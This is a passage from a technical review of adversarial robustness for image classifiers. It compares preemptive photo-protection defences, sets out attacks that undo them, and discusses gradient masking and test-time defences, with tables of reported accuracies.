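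- RayS is also query-based but sees only the predicted class. It searches for the direction in which the smallest change alters that class.
- DeCoWA is a transferred attack. It warps the image while computing the perturbation, so that the result depends less on the network used.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with both budgets at 8/255.

| Attack | No protection | Protected |
|---|---|---|
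| AutoAttack | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| CW | 80.8 | 90.0 |
| Square | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| RayS | 86.7 | 93.9 |
| DeCoWA | 87.8 | 93.0 |

Clean accuracy also rose, so some of each gain comes from better labels. Measuring the share of originally correct answers that each attack spoiled removes this effect. Protection cut that share from 21% to 10% for AutoAttack, from 6% to 3% for DeCoWA and from 8% to 2% for RayS, a reduction of roughly half or more even though the attacks work in different ways.

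The five results are less independent than they look. All five attacks are limited to the same small changes, and Square is one of the four attacks that make up AutoAttack. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of its four attacks does, so accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack than under Square alone. If one attack could find every adversarial example within the limit, the other four would be unnecessary. Using several attacks is mainly useful for detecting a defence that has made the gradients misleading without making the image safer.

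If a gradient-free attack does more damage than a gradient-based one, the gradients may be misleading. Square, which is gradient-free, did more damage than CW, by 3.6 points on unprotected images and 2.2 on protected ones. The protection probably didn't cause this gap, since the gap also appears without it. More likely, CW ran at weak settings, because PGD, another gradient-based attack, cut the same unprotected model's accuracy to 77.1%, almost exactly Square's figure.

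RayS and DeCoWA do little harm to this target, and much of the reason for the high figures against them is the model's own robustness. Transferred attacks do far more harm to standard models, and Liang and Pun tested sharpening on those.

The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper also tests the defence against a randomised variant of AutoAttack, which averages gradients over 20 runs and is meant for defences whose outputs vary from run to run. On another robust model, RaWideResNet-70-16, the defence raised accuracy from 73.4% to 85.7% under this variant and from 72.8% to 85.6% under the standard version. Similar results are expected because neither the protected image nor the target changes between runs.

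Wang and colleagues compared pictures of protective and adversarial perturbations and noticed that the defence is more likely to succeed when the two look alike. They looked at only a few examples, but if the pattern holds generally, the defence may be less reliable against attacks that look nothing like a gradient perturbation.

### Other norms, images and budgets

Wang and colleagues also changed the norm, the dataset and the size of the attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent and the share of failures that protection removed.

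| Test | No protection | Protected | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, l2 | 70.4 | 83.1 | 43 |
| ImageNet (Swin-L), AutoAttack, l-infinity | 67.0 | 78.2 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, l-infinity 4/255 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, l-infinity 16/255 | 38.0 | 60.3 | 36 |

The l2 result is encouraging because the defence was computed under an l-infinity limit. However, the defender could change the image more than the attacker could, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance far above the attacker's limit of 0.5. Moon and colleagues' l2 tests are a stricter comparison because they limited both sides to 0.5.

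The relative improvement is smallest on ImageNet. The 78.2% for Swin-L is slightly above the 77.1% in the first version of the paper, and about two thirds of the failures remained in both cases.

At 16/255, the attacker has twice the defender's budget and can use half of it to undo the whole protective perturbation. In the two-number example, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 could move the protected input to (0.1, 0.3) and succeed. On CIFAR-10, protection still added 22.3 points, the largest gain in the table. The 16/255 budget also matches the δ + ε test recommended earlier for defence-aware attackers, because δ and the usual ε are both 8/255.

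Both budget tests used PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures, as it did for Moon and colleagues' method.

### How many images the tests used

In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues tuned the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on another 1,000. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 photos from the 2017 competition. The latest version doesn't state the size of its main tests.

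They also checked whether 1,000 images were enough. One robust model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.07% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 71.4% on 1,000 of them, and 68% on 100.

If the newer tests also used 1,000 images, each accuracy in the tables has a sampling error of roughly two to three points either way. Most of the gains from protection are much larger than that, but a one-point difference between two defences would mean little unless the researchers compared them image by image.

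### Attacks missing from the tests

Wang and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks. This is a small gap, because a successful targeted attack also produces a wrong label, so under the same budget a perfect targeted attack can't fool the model on more images than a perfect untargeted one. A defender who fears a particular insulting tag still has reason to test for it, since the risk of that tag may be much lower than the risk of any error at all.

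Their tests also leave out several changes that a small-norm margin doesn't cover:

- An adversarial patch can replace part of the picture completely. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image can have an l2 length of 8.7, against the usual budget of 0.5.
- A rotation of a few degrees moves edges, and a pixel near an edge can jump from dark to bright.
- A colour shift can be large but look natural. Brightening a whole photo by a tenth of the full range changes every value by over three times 8/255.
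- A semantic change alters the content, for example by putting the same object in front of a different background.

An attacker who intercepts a photo could make any of these changes with ordinary editing software. Some are visible, but a user who never sees the intercepted copy won't notice them.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for robust models that tests a classifier on attacks its developers didn't use in training. The attacks include simulated fog and snow, warping, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG files store. The software optimises each distortion to cause an error, for example by adjusting where the snow falls.

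They found that making a model more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to others. They trained models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against l-infinity attacks with increasing budgets, and scored each model on each attack relative to models trained against that attack. The table gives budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Training budget | Score against l-infinity attacks | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
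|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to a budget of 4, as expected from the margin argument. Beyond that, the unforeseen score falls, while the l-infinity score keeps rising up to a budget of 16. Training against l2 attacks did better on unforeseen attacks, with a best average of 50.7. These results are about training, but a preemptive defence designed to produce a large l-infinity margin could have the same trade-off.

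Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a 2023 version of the paper. It now has 19 attacks, eight of which form the core test. Each attack is a function that takes an image and a set of adjustable variables, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. PGD adjusts those variables instead of the pixels. A model's main score is its average accuracy over the eight core attacks at medium strength. The table shows this score for five models, and their accuracy under PGD and three of the core attacks, all in per cent. JPEG is the frequency attack described above, Elastic warps the image, and Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over it.

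| Model | PGD, 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base (robust) | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base (robust) | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large (standard) | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large (standard) | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-50 (standard) | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

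(Another table in the paper gives DINOv2's accuracy under PGD as 27.7%.)

The robust models are far better against the JPEG attack but worse than the two large standard models against warping and polygons. The large models also differ in size and training data, which may explain some of these results. Even so, a high score under PGD doesn't ensure a high score on the other attacks.

The baseline table lists classifiers on ordinary photos with no preemptive defence, and Wang and colleagues didn't use the benchmark, so any estimate of how protection would perform on it is a rough guess. Protection has mainly helped targets that were already robust, so it might improve the robust ConvNeXt's 39.0% against the JPEG attack but would probably do little for its 2.5% against Kaleidoscope. Kaleidoscope also draws polygons over the photo, which may cover the faint protective perturbation.

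In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models under 23 shifts in the data and six unforeseen types of attack, and found that robustness often drops sharply. They also report an almost perfect linear trend between a model's robustness on familiar data and its robustness on shifted data. A defender can use this trend to choose a target model but not to predict the effect of modifying a photo, because it only compares models with each other. Another benchmark, *MultiRobustBench*, provides a leaderboard for robustness to several attacks at once, and separates attacks the defender knew about from those the defender did not.

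### A test protocol

1. Choose the surrogate, labelling classifier, budget and step sizes on one set of images, then test on another set of at least 1,000 with known labels. Fix these choices before the final test.
2. Pick several targets that are independent of the surrogate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) offers a good model for this. Its researchers used four robust classifiers to create their test images, then took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench and excluded seven that were the same as those classifiers, smaller variants of them, or built on their weights.
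3. Run AutoAttack on the original images and on the protected ones, with the same budget and measured from the image under attack. Report clean accuracy for both sets as well.
4. Repeat the test in other norms, and at half and twice the budget. For a wider range, follow *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which combines AutoAttack's four attacks in each of three norms with 11 ordinary kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression.
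5. Add a query-based attack and a transferred attack. If either does more damage than the gradient attacks, give the gradient attacks more steps and restarts before trusting their results.
6. Measure the margin itself on a sample of photos with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the model. Scionis and colleagues combine several such attacks. A wider margin in l-infinity but not in l2 would show that the protection is specific to one norm.
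7. Run the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks, starting from the protected photo. Use several strengths, because Kang and colleagues found that a model which seemed to resist warping at low strength failed at higher strength. Keep these attacks out of the tuning; Kaufmann and colleagues set aside the other eleven for that purpose.
8. Add patches, rotations and colour shifts if an attacker could use them. For rotations, try every angle in a plausible range and count the photo as lost if any angle fools the target.
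9. Repeat random attacks with different seeds. *GateDrain*, for instance, is a 2026 study of attacks on systems that pass difficult inputs from a local device to the cloud. In *GateDrain* (2026), the main runs used 1,000 images, and two further seeds changed the results for attackers who knew the defence by at most 0.2 points.
10. Test defence-aware attackers separately, and don't average their results with those of unaware attackers.
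11. Report each attack on its own line, then the share of photos that survived all of them. An attacker needs only one method that works, and an average such as the robust ConvNeXt's 22.3% can hide an attack that leaves it with 2.5%.

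## Testing whether an attacker can undo the protection

Most published tests use an attacker who takes the protected image for the original. A real attacker may know that the image is protected, because anyone can download software meant for ordinary users, and both Moon and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have released their code. An attacker who recovers the original can attack it as if it had never been protected. The decisive test of a preemptive defence is therefore reversion, in which someone who knows the method tries to remove the protective perturbation. Researchers test other defences in a similar way. For example, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) uses attacks aimed at the whole defence to re-test defences that adapt when an input arrives.

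Moon and colleagues concluded that the original images were difficult to recover from the protected ones. Wang and colleagues later removed the benefit of that protection, and most of the benefit of their own method.

### Running the optimisation in reverse

In Moon and colleagues' test, the attacker knows the target model and every setting of the defence, and tries to recover the original image from the protected one. It starts from the protected image and runs the defence's bi-level algorithm with the update reversed. In each round, it simulates an attack on its current estimate of the original, then changes the estimate to raise the loss that the attack reaches, whereas the defender lowered it. The estimate stays within δ of the protected image because the original is within that distance. Finally, the attacker runs PGD or AutoAttack on the recovered image.

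The recovered image may be slightly off, so an attack that used the full budget could produce an image more than ε from the original. Moon and colleagues therefore tried 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget and reported the lowest accuracy.

In the l-infinity test on CIFAR-10, the scoring rule described earlier made this attacker look harmless, with robust accuracy at 86.72%, compared with 81.70% against an unaware attacker. Knowing more can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore that knowledge and attack the protected image directly. The 81.70% figure is therefore a better guide to robust accuracy against an informed attacker, and a cleverer attack could lower it.

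The l2 results are more informative, because a few badly estimated pixels don't disqualify an attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, measured with PGD (ten restarts) for the smoothed classifiers and with AutoAttack for the rest.

| Images and classifier | No protection | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 71.21 | 83.56 | 79.48 |
| CIFAR-10, preemptively robust training | not reported | 89.32 | 80.79 |
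| CIFAR-10, smoothed | 53.01 | 89.98 | 80.71 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 27.58 | 43.32 | 37.49 |
| ImageNet, preemptively robust training | not reported | 43.60 | 47.54 |
| ImageNet, smoothed | 8.61 | 57.24 | 67.72 |

With adversarial training, about two thirds of the gain from protection remains on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the lead of preemptively robust training over adversarial training shrinks from 5.76 points to 1.31. In the last two rows, the aware attacker again appears weaker than the unaware one, so the scoring problem also occurs outside l-infinity.

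### What a random starting point hides

Moon and colleagues found that their attack recovered the original image well when the defence started from that image. When the defence started from a random point within δ of it, about 80% of the recovered images lay near the edge of the permitted ball around the original, and most of the attacked images fell outside it.

Geometry may explain much of this. In 3,072 dimensions, half the volume of an l2 ball lies in the outermost 0.02% of its radius, so a point drawn uniformly from the ball is almost certain to be near the surface. The attacker can reverse the protective steps but can't guess the random offset. That offset is nearly δ long, and Moon and colleagues set δ equal to ε.

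Suppose the recovered image is ε from the original in a random direction, and the attacker adds a change of length ε/4. The two changes will be almost perpendicular, so the attacked image ends up about 1.03ε from the original. The attack then counts as a failure, even if it fools the model.

Random noise of this size has little effect on a classifier, though. The recovered image could be as easy to attack as the original and look the same to the service's users. Moon and colleagues' test shows that the exact original is hard to find, but because they don't report how often their attacks fooled the model regardless of distance, it doesn't show that the protection is hard to remove.

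### Protecting the image a second time

Wang and colleagues' attack, Preemptive Reversion, uses the defence itself. The attacker protects the image again, measures how the second protection changed it, and subtracts that change from the protected image. If x_def is the protected image and Def is the defence, the estimate of the original is

x̃ = x_def − (Def(x_def) − x_def) = 2x_def − Def(x_def)

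In the earlier two-number example, protection moved the input from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.1). A second round would move it to (0.4, 0.0), a change of (0.1, −0.1). Subtracting that change from (0.3, 0.1) recovers the original input, (0.2, 0.2), so the attack that worked before protection works again.

The recovery is exact here because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network it is approximate, but Wang and colleagues observed that the two changes look very similar. The second round uses the same surrogate, usually assigns the same label, and starts from nearly the same point. Its steps also use only the signs of the gradient, so the second change doesn't shrink just because the first has lowered the loss.

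The defence starts its simulated attacks from random noise, so the two rounds differ and some of the protection remains. But the first version of the method averages 20 such attacks at each step, which makes the protection more repeatable and so probably easier to subtract.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the recovered image lies close to the original, assuming that when the input moves by some distance, the protective perturbation changes by at most L times that distance. The first protection moves the image by the length of the protective perturbation, so the error in the recovered image is at most L times that length, apart from random noise. This guarantees a good recovery only if L is well below 1, which they do not show. Steps based on gradient signs can also change abruptly when a gradient entry crosses zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

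The same reasoning suggests a stronger attack. The attacker could compute the protective perturbation at the first estimate, subtract it from x_def to get a second estimate, and repeat. If L is 0.5 and the defence has no randomness, the error halves each time. Preemptive Reversion is the first round of this procedure, so the model's accuracy after it may be higher than it would be against an attacker who runs more rounds.

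### Telling recovery from damage

A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a reversion attack worked, because heavy compression can lower accuracy by destroying detail without restoring the original image. Wang and colleagues therefore count a reversion attack as successful only if accuracy falls to the level without protection and the image moves closer to the original.

In the first version of their paper, they used the deliberately mislabelled runs mentioned earlier to distinguish recovery from damage. Protection had lowered clean accuracy in those runs, so a successful reversion would raise it, while damage would lower it further. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent on a target that scored 93.5% before protection. The labels in the last row came from an accurate classifier.

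| Protection | Protected | JPEG | DiffPure | Reversion, wrong surrogate | Reversion, right surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-level, its own surrogate | 91.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 93.1 |
| Bi-level, PreActResNet-18 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, poor labels | 91.3 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, accurate labels | 95.5 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.0 |

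Only reversion with the right surrogate raised accuracy in the first three rows. Every method lowered accuracy in the last row, so it would be hard to tell from that row alone which of them had removed the protection.

The latest version measures the effect on robust accuracy, using an attacker who knows the surrogate. Without protection, the target's robust accuracy was 74.0%.

| Protection | Before reversion | After reversion | Gain remaining |
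|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 86.3 | 76.2 | 2.2 points |
| Bi-level | 80.5 | 73.6 | none |

Reversion removed 82% of the gain from Wang and colleagues' method and all of the gain from the bi-level method. Wang and colleagues present their method's remaining 2.2 points as a margin over the undefended model, but a difference that small could be largely sampling error if the test used about 1,000 images.

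Wang and colleagues probably reach a different conclusion from Moon and colleagues largely because they score the attacker differently. Moon and colleagues required the attacker to produce an image within ε of one it had never seen. Wang and colleagues test whether the recovered image is as vulnerable as an unprotected one, which matters more to a user whose photo gets the wrong tag.

### Keeping the surrogate secret

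Wang and colleagues reply that the attacker won't normally know the surrogate, because users can choose their own and keep the choice private. They report that reversion fails when the attacker has only partial knowledge, such as the surrogate's architecture but not its weights. They acknowledge that requiring users to configure the defence is a limitation.

This reply doesn't help the bi-level method as Moon and colleagues designed it, because that method uses the target model as its surrogate. An attacker who has the target's weights, as both groups assume in their main tests, therefore has everything needed for reversion.

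If the defence uses a separate surrogate, keeping the choice of surrogate secret is a weak safeguard. Security engineers generally expect a method to stay secure even if everything except a key is disclosed, and they make the key too long to guess. Here the key is the choice of a robust model, and few robust models are publicly available for any one set of classes. A choice among 100 of them is equivalent to a key of less than seven bits, whereas a modern encryption key usually has at least 128. The papers also name the method's default surrogates, which many users would probably keep.

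An attacker could try every candidate and run the defence on each recovered image. If the candidate is right, the result should roughly match the protected image. An attacker who has the target model could skip this check, attack all the recovered images and send whichever one fools the model.

A private surrogate would be harder to guess, but someone would have to train it, and few users can run adversarial training. A company could train a surrogate and put it in its app, but then every copy of the app would contain the secret. If the company kept the surrogate on its server, users would have to send their unprotected photos there, and the company would have to secure that connection. Once it had done so, it might as well sign the photos on the server too.

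### How good the wrong surrogate has to be

The case for secrecy also depends on which substitute model the attacker chooses. Wang and colleagues assume in their proof that an attacker who doesn't know the surrogate uses a standard model, whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to those of robust models. But an attacker who has read about the defence would know that it needs a robust surrogate, and would choose a robust substitute.

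Let c be the cosine between the true protective perturbation and the one computed on the substitute, and suppose the two have the same length. Subtracting the substitute's perturbation in full leaves the image at

√(2 − 2c)

times its previous distance from the original. This is less than 1 only if c is above 0.5. Wang and colleagues write that even moderate alignment gives a clear improvement over doing nothing, but at a cosine of 0.49, the highest gradient similarity they measured between a robust surrogate and their target, full subtraction would move the image slightly further away.

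An attacker can do better by subtracting only the fraction c of the perturbation, which reduces the image's distance to √(1 − c²) times its previous value. When c is 0.49, this factor is 0.87, a modest recovery. Even if full subtraction fails in a test, this attack might still work, as might one that combines several substitutes.

Wang and colleagues want protection that transfers between models and is hard to undo, but these two goals are in some tension. They rely on robust models having similar gradients, so that protection computed on one also works on another. The more similar those gradients are, the better an attacker can undo the protection using a substitute model.

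Secrecy also doesn't help against an attacker who doesn't try to recover the original. An attacker with the target's gradients can use a larger perturbation budget on the protected image, as in the earlier test at 16/255. This makes the change more visible but requires no knowledge of the surrogate.

### Compression and purification

JPEG compression and purification are obvious choices for an attacker who knows only that some protection exists, because neither requires knowledge of the defence. Wang and colleagues compressed protected images at quality 50 and separately ran them through the purifier DiffPure. Neither method restored the original accuracy in the mislabelling test, and Wang and colleagues report in the latest version of the paper that both failed again.

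The first version also contains evidence that protection still works when the service itself purifies its inputs. The table gives percentage accuracy on images purified with DiffPure before classification. In the robust-accuracy column, AutoAttack perturbed the images before purification.

| Target and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, unprotected | 91.4 | 78.1 |
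| WideResNet-94-16, protected | 94.2 | 89.1 |
| Swin-L, unprotected | 88.8 | 73.7 |
| Swin-L, protected | 93.3 | 82.9 |

Clean accuracies for protected and unprotected images differ by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on ImageNet. They would be about the same if DiffPure had erased the protection. Wang and colleagues suggest that protective perturbations contain broad or meaningful features, such as shapes, which a purifier doesn't treat as noise.

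Their mathematical argument for this is unsound, however. They assume that a purifier brings any two nearby images closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most κ, which is below 1. They conclude that the purified image stays at least

(1 − κ) · ‖δ_def‖ − (the purifier's change to the original)

from the original, where δ_def is the protective perturbation. Consider a purifier that turns every image near the original into the original. Then κ is 0 and the purifier doesn't change the original, so the formula says the error is at least as large as the whole protective perturbation. The true error is zero. A purifier that brings images closer together is, if anything, better placed to remove the protection.

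The experimental result is still useful, but it covers one purifier at one strength per dataset. An attacker could use the public code to make pairs of original and protected images, then train a network on them to remove the protection. Such a network would learn what the protection looks like, including features that a general-purpose purifier does not remove.

### Inverting the sharpening filter

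Liang and Pun sharpen every photo with the same published 3-by-3 filter, whose only setting is its strength α. The method has no surrogate model to keep secret. They tested whether the benefit remains after JPEG compression, but not whether it remains after an attacker inverts the filter.

A filter of this kind should be easy to invert in theory. It multiplies each spatial frequency in the image by a fixed number, so an attacker can undo the sharpening by dividing each frequency by its number. For Liang and Pun's filter, that number ranges from 1 for a uniform area to 1 + 12α for the most strongly amplified patterns, which is 4 at α = 0.25. Since the number is never below 1, the filter doesn't erase any frequency, and the division doesn't magnify the small rounding errors in an image file.

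The recovery would be imperfect, partly because the method clips any value that sharpening pushes below 0 or above 1, which loses information at very dark and very bright edges. The attacker also has to account for how border pixels are handled and for any compression after sharpening. The attacker doesn't know the sharpening strength, but it is a single number, so they can try several values between 0.05 and 0.30.

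Once an attacker inverts the sharpening, a transferred attack should work about as well as it does on an unprotected photo, so most of the sharpening's benefit would probably disappear.

Removing the sharpening might even help the attack directly. Liang and Pun averaged the adversarial perturbations computed on ten classifiers and compared the average with the filter's response to the same image. The two pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.2, much further from zero than chance would produce in an image with 150,528 numbers. Softening a photo therefore moves it slightly in a direction that harms many classifiers, and an attacker might gain by making it softer than the original.

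Liang and Pun's JPEG test doesn't show whether an attacker could undo the sharpening with an inverse filter. JPEG compression discards fine detail from all photos, sharpened or not, whereas an inverse filter is designed to remove exactly what the sharpening added.

### Who has run these tests

A brief search found no independent attacks on preemptive defences. The only reversion tests it found were by Moon and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, who each tested their own defence. Wang and colleagues' attack on the bi-level method comes closest to an outside test, and it removed the method's whole benefit.

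A useful outside test would give the attacker the algorithm and a list of public robust models, but not the name of the surrogate. The attacker would try each model, repeat the subtraction several times and vary how much to subtract. The tester would then attack every recovered image on the target and count the defence as having failed on a photo if any of the attacks worked. The tester would report the distance from the original separately, instead of using it to disqualify attacks, so that a defender could decide how much visible change to allow in a successful attack.

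## Defences that change the network's own forward pass or gradients

The word "proactive" also covers defences that alter the network before deployment to make later attacks fail. Only the service that runs the network can make these changes, because a user who uploads a photo doesn't control the network. Many such defences looked strong in their first tests but later failed against attacks designed to account for the change.

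### Random activations

A network's activations are the numbers each layer passes to the next. Stochastic activation pruning drops some of them at random in every forward pass and scales up the rest to compensate. The attacker's gradient then varies from pass to pass, so a step that raises the loss in one pass may not raise it in the next.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, overcame the randomness by averaging the gradient over repeated passes, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). With perturbations of up to about 8/255, they reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Randomised smoothing also relies on noise, but averaging gradients doesn't invalidate its certificates.

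### Raising the network's confidence

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer in front of a trained classifier. The classifier first predicts a label for the incoming image. The layer then takes two gradient steps that lower the loss on that label, moving each pixel value by 0.15 per step, and the classifier processes the result. The total change can reach 0.3, almost ten times an attacker's usual limit of 8/255, but it doesn't need to be imperceptible because only the classifier receives the altered image.

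On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21% and left clean accuracy at 88.25%. On four other robust classifiers, the gain was 18 to 21 points.

The calculation is similar to preemptive protection by plain descent but runs after the attack. If the attacked image fools the classifier, the layer strengthens the wrong answer. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any image that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one. They conclude that the defended classifier is at least as robust in the worst case, but their premise implies that it is at most as robust.

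*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* attributes the apparent gain to the layer making the classifier highly confident about nearly every image, which flattens the loss and leaves gradient-based attacks with little gradient to follow. RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted class, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the layer. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

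### Learned activation scaling

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module called A3 near the end of a network. At that point, the activations form several hundred channels, each a grid of responses to one learned pattern. The module works in three steps:

1. A learned mask m selects some of the channels, based on each channel's average activation.
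2. The module adds up the sizes of all the activations to get s₁, and the sizes of those in the selected channels to get s₂. It then computes f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).
3. It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f.

For example, if s₁ is 999 and s₂ is 99, f is two thirds, so the selected channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two thirds.

During adversarial training, the network also runs in an amplifying mode, which enlarges the channels instead of shrinking them. One extra loss term penalises the network when the shrunken activations of an attacked image give a worse answer than the amplified activations. Another pushes the outputs for clean and attacked images closer together. After training, the network uses only the shrinking mode.

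Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module switched off, which separates the effect of the scaling from the effect of the training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
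| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

Switching the module on adds 7.1 points of accuracy under PGD but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. The scaling therefore seems mainly to make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, and most of the three-point gain under AutoAttack comes from the training. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, the full method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.18% to 51.62%.

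Gonçalves and colleagues checked that accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps or has a larger budget, and that the query-based Square attack does less damage than the gradient attacks. These checks are sensible, but none uses an attack designed for A3. An obvious one would compute perturbations with the module off and submit them with it on. The mask formula also contains random noise, and if the noise stays on after training, the attack should average over it.

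### Noise followed by filtering

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that processes every image before it enters the network, both in training and in use. The defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 46/255, then applies a bilateral filter many times. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close by and similar in colour. It smooths flat areas but keeps edges sharp.

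They argue that adding noise and filtering block different attacks. Noise moves an attacked image out of a thin region of misclassified images, but not out of a large one. Filtering moves the image back towards ordinary images, which fails if misclassified images lie very close to the original.

Their results on a network without adversarial training at first seem to support this. Accuracy under an l-infinity gradient attack was 0.2% without preprocessing, 1.0% with the filter, 25.5% with noise and 36.5% with both. An attack that averaged over the noise cut accuracy with both to 18.9%, although it drew only two noise samples per step.

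They then combined the preprocessing with adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The last column uses the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness.

| Network | No preprocessing, AutoAttack | Preprocessing, AutoAttack | Preprocessing, averaged AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.28 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
| WideResNet-28-10, long training | 64.40 | 73.08 | 70.9 |
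| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.41 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

Averaging removes between a quarter and just over half of the gain. It also reverses the headline comparison by lowering the largest network's score from 74.32% to 73.00%, below the 73.71% of the best earlier network that Stalder and colleagues cite. The earlier network isn't random, so averaging wouldn't change its score. The new network still needed far less training to get that close.

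Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients on the filtered image, which they treat as the preprocessor's average output. At the usual budget, preprocessing still added at least 5.5 points against this attack. At larger budgets, a striking advantage seen under other attacks disappeared, and they suspect the filter had been hiding useful gradients. The filter's weights depend on the noisy pixels, so filtering the noiseless image only approximates the true average, and a stronger attack may exist.

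### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves nearby inputs that the model gets wrong. If the earlier two-number model, with score 2x₁ − x₂, first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1, a tiny change to (0.2, 0.2) no longer affects the score. The gradient there is zero, so a gradient attack cannot start. The nearby input (0.1, 0.3) still scores −0.1, which is a wrong answer.

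An attacker can get past the rounding by keeping it in the forward pass and ignoring it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (2, −1) again, and one step leads to (0.1, 0.3). Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only.

They distinguish three causes of masking in defences and give a remedy for each:

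- A step such as rounding makes the gradient missing or wrong. BPDA supplies a substitute.
- Randomness makes the gradient vary from pass to pass. EOT averages it.
- A long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop inside the defence, makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

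Masking can also arise by accident. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes it in heavily quantised networks, which round their internal numbers to save memory. Attackers can get around it by computing the perturbation on the full-precision version and using it against the quantised one.

### A trigger that makes gradients differ

In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) try to stop transferred attacks by making a network's gradients unlike those of other networks. They train the network on each image with and without a fixed pattern τ, the trigger. The network learns to give the right answer when the trigger is present and to guess evenly among the classes when it is absent. When the network is deployed, the service running it adds τ to every incoming image.

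Subtracting τ is then a quick way to raise the loss on any image. A perturbation computed on an ordinary network is unlikely to point in that direction, so it should do less harm. If the loss changes linearly between the plain and the triggered image, Yu and colleagues show that an attack can raise the average loss to at most

(ε/ε_t) · ln C

where ε is the attacker's budget, ε_t is the size of the trigger and C is the number of classes. With ten classes and an attack of 8/255, the limit is 0.29 for a trigger of 64/255. For a trigger of 8/255 it is 2.30, the loss from pure guessing, because the attacker can cancel the trigger completely.

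The linear assumption fails for large triggers. Accuracy under transferred PGD rose from 15.38% with a trigger of 1/255 to 75.29% at 16/255, but was slightly lower at 32/255 and 64/255. Yu and colleagues got better results by training the trigger together with the network. The table compares the accuracy (%) of this version with that of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The third column is an average over seven transferred attacks, and the last is an average over four.

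| Defence | Clean | Attacker uses an ordinary surrogate | Attacker copies the defender's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.25 | 15.16 | 17.01 |
| Adversarial training | 83.31 | 82.26 | 67.32 |
| Learned trigger | 91.93 | 83.91 | 62.04 |

An attacker who knows the training method but not the weights does much more damage to both defences. Under such attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the learned trigger scored 60.97% and adversarial training scored 46.01%.

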